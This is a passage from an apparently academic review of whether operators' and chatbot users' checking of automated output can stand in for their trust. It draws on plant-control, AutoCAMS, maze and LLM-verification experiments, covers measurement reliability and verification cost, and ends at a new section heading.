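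The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of a component spread to other functions of the same component, but not to independent components. An operator who distrusts one pump may therefore watch it closely and ignore the rest of the plant. A researcher who counts how often the operator looks at the screen as a whole, rather than at each component, could miss this.

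Trust and monitoring can be inversely related in two ways. Each operator may watch a bad pump more closely than a good one, which is a relation within a person, or suspicious operators may watch every pump more closely than trusting operators do, which is a relation between people. Evidence for one does not establish the other. Using checking to compare two operators' trust requires the relation between people, while using it to tell whether one operator's trust grew from March to June requires the relation within a person.

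Later researchers rebuilt the plant to retest another of Muir and Moray's findings, that trust rests first on faith in a machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, repeated the experiment with 12 students and found that dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, also failed to confirm that trust starts from faith. Both results concern how trust develops, but Lee (2020) also compared trust with the operators' performance score, their number of manual control actions and the time they left the pumps on automatic. None of these measures shows where an operator looked, so Lee's results neither support nor weaken the finding about monitoring.

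### Missed failures and eye movements

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. When the system was more reliable, participants trusted it more and monitored it less effectively. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation on the same subject, also compares individual operators. Those who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation were worse at monitoring overall.

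These studies judged monitoring by how well people detected failures, so they are open to Moray and Inagaki's objection that someone can look often enough and still miss a failure. Reliability may also have affected trust and detection separately. A more reliable system gives people more reason to trust it, but it also fails less often, and people may be worse at noticing rare events however much they trust the system. Bailey's comparison between operators avoids this problem only if the trusting and the suspicious operators worked with equally reliable systems. Detection also depended on much besides trust. The complexity of the monitoring task was among the most important influences, and people did worse when the displays were harder to interpret.

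Eye movements are more direct evidence of how often people look. Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, combined three of their research group's experiments. They distinguished Lee and See's three dimensions of trust. Performance-based trust concerns how well the system does its job, process-based trust concerns whether it works in a suitable way, and purpose-based trust concerns whether its designers built it for what the user wants. People with higher performance-based trust looked less often at the task the automation was handling. The researchers found no such correlation for the other two dimensions.

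This supports premise 1, that people check a system more when they expect more errors from it, because performance-based trust is the dimension closest to an expectation about errors. It also limits what a count of looks can measure, so a questionnaire that mixes performance, process and purpose should correlate less well with looking than one about performance alone. But three experiments may have been too few to detect weak correlations for process and purpose.

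In the preprint *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) followed 75 people over three sessions. Participants did a manual tracking task while monitoring a system, aided by signals that were right 70% of the time. Over the sessions, performance-based trust rose but the other two dimensions of trust did not, and participants looked less and less at the monitoring task. It made no difference whether the experimenters described the signalling system as automation or as something more autonomous.

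The opposite trends are consistent with growing trust leading people to look less. But practice with the displays over three sessions might also have let participants take in more at each look, and boredom could have made them look less too. Any two things that change steadily over three sessions will be correlated, so the evidence would be stronger if the people whose trust rose most also cut back most on looking.

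### Intended monitoring and actual use

Merritt and colleagues, in *Automation-induced complacency potential*, also asked their 475 participants to imagine being very busy and say how often they would monitor a system in five situations, such as riding in a self-driving car or using the autopilot in a full passenger jet. Participants answered on a scale from "never" to "constantly". Their answers correlated at −0.42 with a new scale on attitudes to monitoring, which included the statement "It's not usually necessary to pay much attention to automation when it is running". The article is inconsistent about the direction of the relation, but the wording of this statement suggests that people who thought monitoring unnecessary said they would do less of it.

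The figure of −0.42 relates an attitude towards monitoring to an intention to monitor, so it does not measure the link between trust and checking. Merritt and colleagues measured trust separately, with a six-item questionnaire about people's general tendency to trust machines. When they used this and four other scales together to predict the answers about monitoring, the coefficient for trust was −0.12, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08). The coefficient for high expectations of a machine's performance was −0.27. Each coefficient reflects only what the other scales do not already predict, so the simple correlation for trust may be stronger. The larger coefficient for expectations fits the eye-movement results, although the expectations scale was not very consistent in this sample.

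Participants answered all 60 questions in a single survey. People who want to appear consistent may match their stated intentions to the attitudes they have just expressed, which would strengthen the correlation. The correlation could be weaker in real situations. Merritt and colleagues suggest that people may monitor more when the danger is real, and if nearly everyone monitors a lot, attitudes can have little effect on how much they monitor.

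In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators handle four simulated flight tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. The aviators could hand any task to automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable. They filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology before the trials, and Jian and colleagues' twelve-item trust questionnaire after each one. Neither questionnaire predicted how they used the automation (all *p* > 0.48). The type of task and the workload were better predictors. Aviators were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management than the other tasks, and they accepted more prompts to use the automation when their workload was higher.

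Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap". But a correlation of 0 among 17 people is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.48 and 0.48, so trust could still have had a considerable effect. The study also measured use, not checking. The researchers recorded the aviators' eye movements but left them out of this analysis.

Across many experiments, people's trust was also a poor guide to how much they relied on automation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of trust and reliance (which they call dependence) and found that the average correlation between the two across people was "quite low". In experiments that varied how reliable the automation was, higher reliability increased both trust and reliance, but it increased trust ratings twice as fast.

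People's confidence in their own ability may be part of the explanation. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) found in experiments on warehouse management and on detecting hostile ships that people used automation more when their trust in it was high compared with their confidence in themselves. If use depended only on trust minus self-confidence, and the two varied independently and by the same amount, half the variation in use would come from self-confidence. The correlation between trust and use would then be 0.71, even with perfect measurements.

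Even if trust correlates weakly with reliance, it may not correlate as weakly with checking. Operators A and B relied on the aid equally, but only A checked it. Checking might therefore reveal more about trust than reliance does, particularly when the system is usually right.

The studies compared such different things that averaging their results into a single correlation would make little sense.

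| Study | Trust measure | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muir and Moray | Ratings of the plant's automation | Monitoring | Inverse relationship |
| Bailey and Scerbo | Operators' reported trust | Monitoring performance | Higher reliability raised trust and lowered performance |
| Sato and colleagues (2023) | Performance, process and purpose | Looks at the automated task | Negative correlation for performance only |
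| Sato, Chancey and Yamani | Performance, process and purpose | Looks at the automated task | Performance-based trust rose while looks declined |
| Merritt and colleagues | General tendency to trust machines | Intended monitoring | −0.12 alongside other scales, not significant |
| Ranes and colleagues | General tendency and trust after each trial | Use of automation | No relation detected |
| Patton and Wickens | Trust ratings across many studies | Dependence | Low average correlation |

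### Why a strong relation can look weak

Even if trust strongly affects checking, a study may find only a weak correlation because researchers measure both imperfectly. In statistics, the reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences and not chance. The term applies here to a questionnaire or a count of checks, not to the machine. If chance errors in the two measures are unrelated, then

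observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of trust measure × reliability of checking measure).

The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, which is the variation two measures share divided by the product of their standard deviations. Chance errors increase the standard deviations but not the shared variation. If one measure has a reliability of 0.5, for example, the variance of its scores is twice that of the real differences, so its standard deviation is √2 times too large and the correlation is multiplied by √0.5.

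Suppose the true correlation between trust and checking is −0.6, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the count of checks has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation will be −0.6 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about −0.38.

A computer log that records every click correctly can still have a reliability of only 0.5, because it contains only what a person happened to do on a few occasions. Someone who usually checks half of all diagnoses may check only one of the next five, or as many as four. Suppose people's long-run checking rates average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and each decision to check is independent of the last. The table gives the reliability of the observed rate and the correlation a researcher would find with the same questionnaire and the same true correlation of −0.6.

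| Diagnoses per person | Reliability of checking rate | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.49 | −0.37 |
| 20 | 0.79 | −0.48 |
| 100 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

When each person makes five diagnoses, as at the chemical plant, chance accounts for about half the differences between people's checking rates. A detection test with a single failure is even cruder, because each person either catches the failure or misses it.

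Single-question trust ratings have the same problem. If one question has a reliability of 0.4, twelve equally good questions with independent errors have a combined reliability of 0.89. If checking were measured perfectly, a true correlation of −0.6 between trust and checking would appear as −0.38 with one question and −0.57 with twelve. Shortening the questionnaire to avoid interrupting people therefore makes it harder to tell whether measuring checks could replace the questionnaire.

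The correlation is also weaker when trust varies less within the sample. Laboratory participants often receive the same training and use the same aid, so their trust may vary less than the general public's. If the true correlation is −0.6 in a broad population, it falls to −0.35 in a group whose trust varies half as much, provided that everything else affecting checking varies as before. Chance errors then make up a larger share of the differences in scores. With the same amount of error as in the first example, the questionnaire's reliability falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the checking count's from 0.5 to 0.42, so the observed correlation is only −0.16.

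Checking can also reach a ceiling. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study opened nearly all the necessary readings, so even a student who seriously doubted the aid could hardly have opened more than the others.

Finally, researchers can obscure a relation between stated trust and checking by pooling repeated measurements from several people. Suppose operator D looks after a small pump and operator E looks after a large boiler, and each rates their trust from 1 to 7 in each of three sessions.

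| Session | D's trust | D's looks per minute | E's trust | E's looks per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Both operators check one fewer time per minute for each point their trust rises, so the correlation within each person is perfectly negative. But E has higher average trust and also checks more, because a boiler failure would be more dangerous. Across all six measurements, the correlation is therefore +0.2. An analysis that separates each person's average from their changes over time would show the negative relation. Even then, ratings and checks may change by different amounts after a failure.

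These effects make it risky to dismiss the theory because of one weak correlation, but researchers could also use them to excuse any disappointing result. A researcher can reverse the formula by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. An observed −0.38 then becomes −0.6 if the checking count has a reliability of 0.5, but −0.78 if its reliability is 0.3. The correction is therefore only convincing if the researcher has estimated the reliabilities separately, for example by comparing each person's checks in odd- and even-numbered trials.

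### Replacing a questionnaire with a count

A correlation of −0.38 would not help the observer much in comparing operators A and B. If trust scores and checking rates are both normally distributed, the person who checks less has the higher trust score in about 62% of randomly chosen pairs, while guessing would be right in 50%. Some of the mistakes are due to errors in the questionnaire, but even compared with people's true trust, the observer would be right only about 64% of the time. These figures assume a true correlation as strong as −0.6, which none of the studies has established.

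Comparisons between groups are more promising because chance differences between individuals tend to average out. A designer could randomly assign people to two versions of a system and treat less checking in one group as tentative evidence that the group trusts its version more. The versions would have to be equally easy to check and leave people with the same amount of other work. The designer should also be cautious about the size of the difference, because checking will change less than trust ratings if it responds to reliability as slowly as dependence does in Patton and Wickens's review.

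To track changes in one person's trust during a session, a researcher could ask for trust ratings at a few points and use checks to estimate trust in between. The researcher would first use the ratings to see whether the person checks less as trust rises, and by how much. This relationship would have to be estimated separately for each task, because the same person may check a boiler more often than a pump even if they trust the pump less.

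Sato and colleagues found no correlation between looking and answers to questions about process or purpose, so a count of checks is a poor substitute for those questions. Someone who suspects that a company designed its system to serve its own interests may still expect the system to work, and would then have no more reason to watch the gauges than a colleague who thinks well of the company.

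## How an experienced failure changes later checking

A researcher who uses checks to follow a person's trust over time assumes that checking and trust change together. But one wrong diagnosis can change both an operator's trust in an aid and how she checks its next diagnosis, and the two changes may differ in size and duration. In the AutoCAMS experiments, Berlin psychologists studied what happens when people meet a failure during training or early in their work.

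### Hearing about failures and seeing one

Operators can learn that an aid is fallible by being told so or by seeing it fail. In the Berlin experiments, all participants were warned that failures might occur, but only some then experienced one. The comparisons therefore measure the effect of experiencing a failure in addition to being warned. They cannot show the effect of the warning alone, because every group received it.

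In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had a diagnostic aid give some trainees wrong diagnoses during training. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, 21% of participants later followed a wrong diagnosis. These participants had tended to accept the aid's diagnoses without verifying them properly, and the tendency was stronger among those who had never seen the aid fail. Bahner and colleagues also describe a 2006 conference paper by the same three researchers, in which trainees who had met false diagnoses cross-checked later ones more thoroughly than a control group that had only heard about possible failures. The two publications may report on the same participants, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

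The 2008 experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested missed alarms instead. Ten faults occurred during training. The aid detected all ten for one group but missed two for the other. Trainees in the second group had to write down each fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback after every 20-minute unit to make sure they knew about the misses. Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

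In the quiet periods before the first nine faults, trainees who had experienced misses opened about a third more readings than the others (19.1 a minute against 14.4). The difference only just reached statistical significance, and it did not detectably shrink over the nine faults.

When the aid missed the tenth fault, 80% of the people who had only heard about failures did not respond before the situation became extremely critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. At the next miss, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group had apparently learned about as much from one miss during the test as the others had from two in training. But Bahner and colleagues compared monitoring rates only up to the ninth fault, so it is unclear whether the warned group caught up by looking more often. The groups were also so small that each person accounts for about ten percentage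 points.

The trainees who saw the alarm miss two faults in ten learned roughly how often it failed, while the others heard only that it might fail. The benefit could come from seeing the failures or from having a better estimate of the failure rate. To separate the two, an experimenter could tell a third group that the alarm misses about two faults in ten, but train them with an alarm that worked perfectly.

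### Misses and wrong diagnoses

Experiencing missed alarms made no detectable difference to how people checked diagnoses. Most participants followed the aid's final, wrong diagnosis, even though the aid had already missed two faults during the test. Those who followed it came almost equally from both groups.

The 2006 paper reported the reverse. Trainees who had received wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings more often while the aid was silent. In both experiments, people increased the kind of checking that could have exposed the failure they had seen.

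Bahner and colleagues contrast their results with those of Muir and Moray, whose operators' distrust spread from one function of a component to others. The two findings may be compatible, because Muir and Moray asked for trust ratings, whereas Bahner and colleagues recorded clicks. After a missed alarm, an operator could trust the whole aid less but increase only her monitoring. Checking of diagnoses may also have increased, but by too little to detect among 23 people.

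A later experiment is consistent with the Berlin results. In it, 45 people trained on a simulated process and were tested a week later. Participants whose aid had missed faults during training were very prone to error when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis in the test.

An observer could easily overlook this kind of change at the chemical plant. Suppose the aid fails to report a leak, and operator B starts glancing at the gauges every few minutes but still begins each repair as soon as a diagnosis appears. His verification rate for diagnoses stays at 0, so his trust score remains at its maximum, even though an eye tracker would record a sharp increase in monitoring that same afternoon.

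### Two hours of correct advice after a failure

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment divided 88 students into four groups of 22. For two of the groups, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the working session. All groups then received either five correct diagnoses in half an hour or 20 in two hours, followed by a wrong one. Reichenbach and colleagues add that instructors had warned all the students to always cross-check, and that the aid had made no mistakes in the short practice trial. The instructors also told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks, so nobody could anticipate the end.

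The students rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. The researchers hid this question among 17 others about the simulation so that the students would not guess the study's purpose.

Trust was fairly high in both of the two-hour groups after training. It rose further over the first three blocks among students who experienced no early failure, but fell sharply among those who did. In the second group, trust was still visibly lower after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The final wrong diagnosis lowered it again, though by less than the first had.

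Manzey and colleagues conclude that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. This can only be a rough figure, because the last trust rating before the final failure came after 15 correct diagnoses.

Over the same two hours, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. They skipped about a third as many necessary readings. The researchers detected no change from block to block in either group. They also found no difference in verification time between the groups, so timing the students would not have revealed the difference in checking.

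Fewer of the students who had already seen a failure followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 |
| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 |

The difference between nine and two was statistically significant in the researchers' chi-squared test (*p* < 0.03), but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives a *p* of about 0.05.

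Nearly all of the difference comes from the half-hour sessions. But the checking figures of 97.4% and 92.0% come from the two-hour sessions, where three students made the error in one group and two in the other. Manzey and colleagues argue that continued checking reduced the risk of following wrong advice, but the two groups whose checking they compared made the error about equally often. The benefit of an early failure may wear off if people keep opening the readings but stop taking them in. With groups of 22, the whole pattern in the table could also be chance.

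### Two feedback loops

Manzey and colleagues use two feedback loops to explain the effects of experience. In the positive loop, correct advice raises trust, and the operator puts less effort into cross-checks. This usually does no harm, because a reliable aid seldom gives wrong advice, so she learns that she can skip checks and skips more of them. Manzey and colleagues compare this to "learned carelessness", a concept from work on cognitive engineering. In the negative loop, a failure lowers trust and the operator checks more. The researchers expected the negative loop to be much stronger, since earlier studies had found that even one failure could reduce trust considerably.

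The trust ratings support both loops, but the students' behaviour gives weaker support for the positive loop. If correct advice gradually made them careless, they should have opened fewer of the necessary readings in the fourth block than in the first, and more of them should have followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. The researchers detected no decline in checking. Five students followed the wrong diagnosis when it came after 20 correct ones, and six did when it came after five. The instruction to check may have weakened the positive loop. The loop also depends on people skipping checks without bad consequences, and these students skipped few. Operators would have many more opportunities to do so over months at work.

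It may seem irrational for one failure to outweigh many successes, but a careful reasoner can reach a similar result. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a few observations. Someone who has seen *n* correct diagnoses and no wrong ones estimates the chance that the next will be wrong as 1/(*n* + 2). If the aid then makes one error followed by *m* more correct diagnoses, the estimate becomes 2/(*n* + *m* + 3). The two are equal when

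*m* = *n* + 1.

Someone who has seen 19 correct diagnoses therefore needs to see 20 more after an error to return to her earlier estimate of the aid's reliability. The students had seen far fewer, but their instructors had told them that the aid was highly reliable, and a student might weigh that statement as heavily as many correct diagnoses.

The rule also predicts a lasting difference between the groups. Students with no earlier information who saw one error followed by 20 correct diagnoses would put the chance that the next diagnosis is wrong at 2/23, or 8.7%. Those who saw only 20 correct diagnoses would put it at 1/22, or 4.5%. The first estimate is nearly twice the second, which would be a reason for both lower trust and more checking two hours after the failure.

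### When trust recovers and checking does not

After the early failure, students' trust rose from block to block while their checking stayed almost complete. Neither the click log nor the trust ratings would have been enough to infer the other. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects stated trust.

Several features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. Checking was already near its maximum, so it had little room to rise, and a small decline would have been hard to detect with 22 people in each group. Because the failure came at the very beginning, the researchers had no record of how these students checked the aid beforehand and could compare them only with the other group. In that comparison, the students who trusted the aid less also checked it more, as the theory predicts.

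The evidence is therefore stronger that trust and checking change at different times than that they are completely separate. A researcher could still use the click log to rank the two groups by average trust, but not to follow changes in trust within either group. Even in the group without an early failure, trust rose over three blocks with no detectable drop in checking.

After a failure, an operator could, for at least two reasons, keep checking even once her trust has recovered. Opening the gauges may become a habit that no longer depends on doubt. She may also have learned from the failure how much trouble a wrong repair causes, which gives her a reason to check even if she expects few errors. Either would violate premise 2, since something other than the number of errors she expects would have changed.

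Suppose operator B rates his trust in the aid at 6 out of 7, follows a wrong diagnosis, and lowers his rating to 3. He begins to read the gauges before every repair. After three months and many correct diagnoses, his rating is back at 6, but he still reads the gauges every time. A trust score based on his checks would have dropped from 1 to 0 after the failure and stayed there.

These experiments don't show whether operators keep checking for three months. The AutoCAMS students worked for at most two hours after the early failure, and participants in the missed-alarm experiment took their test in the same session as their training with the aid. In the experiment with a week's interval, the differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test, but this may be because everyone met new failures then.

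Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results on experienced failures are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail still followed its next wrong diagnosis, and 18% of the trainees who had experienced misses overlooked the next miss.

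### Errors by language models

A failure can change later checking only if the person finds out about it. In AutoCAMS, the alarm light stays red after a wrong repair, so even a student who accepted a bad diagnosis soon discovers the mistake. A chatbot usually gives no such signal, and the user may never learn that an answer was false.

*Vibe Visualizing* (2026) describes people with little experience of data visualisation who used ChatGPT to make charts. They could report high trust and satisfaction even though the charts averaged 2.4 design flaws, some of which they did not recognise. They rarely verified the output and tended to react only after something appeared to go wrong, so a chart with unnoticed flaws would have counted as a success in the positive loop. When they did notice a problem, their attempts to fix it often failed, and one participant said that a small adjustment had "completely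 wrecked the entire chart".

Other chatbot users say they check even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants said they always verified factual content, and 52% said the same of numbers. If these answers are accurate, an error in that content would do little to increase their checking, because they already verify it every time. But people may check less than they say, particularly when a survey asks what they "always" do.

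When users explained when they trusted or doubted a chatbot, they also mentioned particular kinds of failure. This resembles the effect of missed alarms and wrong diagnoses in the Berlin experiments. Someone who discovers an invented reference might open every citation for the next month but still copy the chatbot's calculations. Users also wanted a chatbot to remember corrections and not repeat the mistake, which AutoCAMS participants had no reason to expect of their aid. If a chatbot did learn from a correction, a user might be justified in checking that point less than before the error.

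*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) calls for more research on how hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, affect users' trust and verification in everyday use. Surveys and interviews can establish what users remember doing after an error. To find out whether they check more than before, a researcher would have to log their checks before the error and for weeks after it, and make sure that they notice the error. A comparison group would only receive a general warning that the chatbot can make mistakes, like the participants in Berlin who had heard about failures but not experienced one.

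## Verification cost as a rival explanation

A user who rarely checks a chatbot's answers, even after discovering an error, may trust it, or she may have found that checking isn't worth the time. Verification cost is the time, effort, skill or money needed to find out whether an output is right. When this cost differs between two people, something other than trust affects how much they check, contrary to premise 2.

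### When a single check is worth making

The square-root rule applies only to monitoring, so a single diagnosis or answer needs a rule of its own. Let *p* be the chance of error as the person sees it, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss that finding it avoids, and *c* the cost of the check. A person who acts without checking expects to lose *pL*. A person who checks first pays *c* and still loses *L* if the check misses an error, so the expected loss is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking is the better choice when

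*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Of these four terms, only *p* reflects how far the person trusts the output to be right.

Suppose a wrong repair at the chemical plant wastes 60 minutes, and reading the gauges exposes 80% of wrong diagnoses. Operator A thinks 5% of the aid's diagnoses are wrong, so a check saves her 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 minutes on average. She checks, because her gauges are beside her desk and take 1 minute to read. Operator B thinks 10% are wrong, so a check would save him 4.8 minutes, but his gauges are in another building and take 5 minutes to read, so he doesn't check. As in the opening example, the plant's records would show A reading the gauges before every repair and B never reading them. The observer who concluded that B trusts the aid more would be wrong, because B expects twice as many errors.

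| Believed chance of error | Average saving from a check | Check takes 1 minute | Check takes 3 minutes | Check takes 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 minutes | Check | Skip | Skip |
| 10% | 4.8 minutes | Check | Check | Skip |

If both operators had the same check to make, their difference in trust would affect their decisions only when the check took between 2.4 and 4.8 minutes.

People may also differ in how well they can check. In the pilot study *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), 86.4% of participants felt able to verify the solution to a simple problem, but only 59.1% felt able to do so for a complex one. If they judged themselves correctly, harder problems reduce *d* and probably raise *c*. Some checks take little effort but find few errors. A chatbot user can ask "Where does it say that?", but *Signals, Evidence, and Context*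 (2026) points out that a request for confirmation can lead back to the system that made the claim.

The loss *L* varies with the task. A quarter of the participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* said they decided whether to verify an answer by considering the possible consequences of a hallucination. One verified information for university essays, where it had to be correct.

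The rule leaves out the option of ignoring the output. *PA-User* (2026) includes this option in a simulation of how people handle AI-generated content. The simulated users accept, verify or discard each item, depending on their trust, the stakes and how much effort they have left. The rule also leaves out what people learn about the system by checking its output. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when people should confirm the steps of an AI agent's work, suggests that as agents make fewer errors, checks will serve less to catch errors and more to keep users' trust accurate.

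### Easy and hard mazes

Testing whether people respond to verification cost requires changing the cost while keeping the system the same. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of studies that did this with 731 online participants. In each maze, participants had to choose the correct exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation, a coloured line along the route to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line crossed a wall.

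Participants who saw only the suggestion had to solve the maze to check it, while those who saw the route drawn as a line could follow it and look for a crossed wall. The researchers measured overreliance, the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. The line made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Other participants got the same route in words ("left, up, right"), which took more effort to check. They accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the line, and about as many as those who had no explanation.

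In a follow-up, the line turned blue after crossing a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, although each was shown only about three.

Another of the studies varied the benefit of a right answer by paying its 114 participants a bonus of 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. The usual pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. If participants expected one suggestion in five to be wrong, even a perfect check was worth at most 0.2 cents at the lower bonus, which is 0.6 seconds of paid time. At the higher bonus it was worth up to 10 cents, or 30 seconds. By this calculation, accepting a suggestion unchecked at the lower bonus was hardly a mistake.

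Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust constant by not telling participants how accurate the AI was or, after training, whether their own answers were right. They asked about trust at the end but did not report the answers, so the explanations may have changed trust too. A line through a wall shows that the AI has made an error, and participants who have seen a few such errors may expect more. The line would then raise *p* as well as lower *c*. The bonus result avoids this problem because participants learn nothing about the AI from the size of a bonus. The studies also measured how often participants accepted errors, not how often they checked, so part of the improvement may come from checks that found more errors, which is a change in *d*.

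Before the maze studies, the same researchers had run two studies in which participants answered questions about Wikipedia text. They made the task harder by lengthening the text from one paragraph to five. The effects looked small, and the researchers stopped both studies early. They later argued that five paragraphs are easy to skim, and at least 17 of 57 participants in one group did describe skimming, scanning or searching. This explanation may well be right, but verification cost can explain any result if researchers decide afterwards which tasks were hard to check, so they need to measure it separately.

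### Explanations that allow a check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the AI's answer. If an AI calls a film review positive and highlights the words that most influenced its answer, a reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the AI is right. But if it says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that says so, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence.

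Fok and Weld tabulated 29 earlier results and recorded whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer in five cases, and the pair did better in all five. The pair did not do better in 21 of the other 24, and in the remaining three it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the experiments after the results were published, and one of the five successes is the maze experiment.

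Even a good explanation may let a participant confirm a suggested answer but not rule it out. In a maze task, for example, a line that crosses a wall proves that the suggested route is impossible, but another route may lead to the same exit, so the participant still has to solve the maze.

Research on medical decision support provides more evidence, though it is less direct. In *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), Lyell and Coiera reviewed 40 studies of people working with automation, six of them in health care, and rated how complex it was to verify the automation in each task. Parasuraman and Manzey had linked complacency to doing several tasks at once, but Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in single tasks, typically when people were making a diagnosis that was complex to verify. This fits the AutoCAMS experiments, in which students checked less completely as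 faults became harder to verify. However, the 40 studies used different systems, and few tested whether automation bias was significantly greater than in a control group.

Experiments on prescribing are less favourable to the cost explanation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, task complexity did not affect how often participants acted on incorrect alerts or missed errors that the system had not flagged. However, a complex prescription is not necessarily harder to verify, so this result does not rule out the cost explanation.

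*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports that fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when prescribing with an alert system that was wrong than when prescribing without one, in both simple and complex tasks. Opening a reference presumably took the same effort either way, so verification cost does not easily explain the difference. More likely, participants trusted the system to catch dangerous prescriptions.

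### Cheaper checks on language-model output

Designers of AI products can lower verification cost by showing users the evidence for an answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three ways of doing this. An AI had extracted answers, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers replaced some of the answers so that about 30% were wrong. Participants judged each answer using the full article, the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, or a language model's explanation.

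People judged the extracted answers faster with the paragraphs or the explanations than with the full article. Those who saw the paragraphs were about as accurate as those who saw the full article, but those who saw the explanations trusted the answers more and detected fewer errors. The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, although its output sometimes included objections. A model instructed to look for mistakes might have helped people more.

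A quicker check can be a worse one, as an invented example shows. Suppose an error is 10% likely and would waste 60 minutes. Reading the full article takes 5 minutes and reading the paragraphs takes 2, and each finds 80% of errors. Reading the explanation takes 1 minute and finds 30%. Net of checking time, reading the full article loses 0.2 minutes on average, reading the paragraphs saves 2.8 and reading the explanation saves 0.8. Reading the explanation is the quickest check and is worth making by the rule, but it saves 2 minutes less than reading the paragraphs.

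Irons and colleagues required a judgement on every answer, so they measured how well people check, not how often they choose to. The same is true of *HoT* (2025), in which 63 students verified language-model answers to arithmetic and reading questions. The students worked faster when each answer highlighted the facts it drew on.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) summarises a fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues in which two passages of evidence were one click away for each claim, and participants could choose whether to look at them. 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. People evidently check a lot when checking is easy and their whole task is to decide whether to accept the AI's verdict. However, attributing this result to how easy checking was would require a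 comparison group for whom the evidence was harder to reach.

A click is also only part of the work of checking. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes that users who follow a citation must still decide whether the source supports the claim. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface meant to help with that decision by matching each claim in an answer to evidence in the source documents. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI's answers less than they did with ordinary citations, but they edited the text about as much. Time pressure, slow responses and a complicated interface kept them from making real use of the evidence. Their trust had fallen, but checking was still too much work, much as it was for operator B. Editing is only an indirect sign of checking, though, since someone can verify a sentence and leave it unchanged.

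### Is saving effort a form of overtrust?

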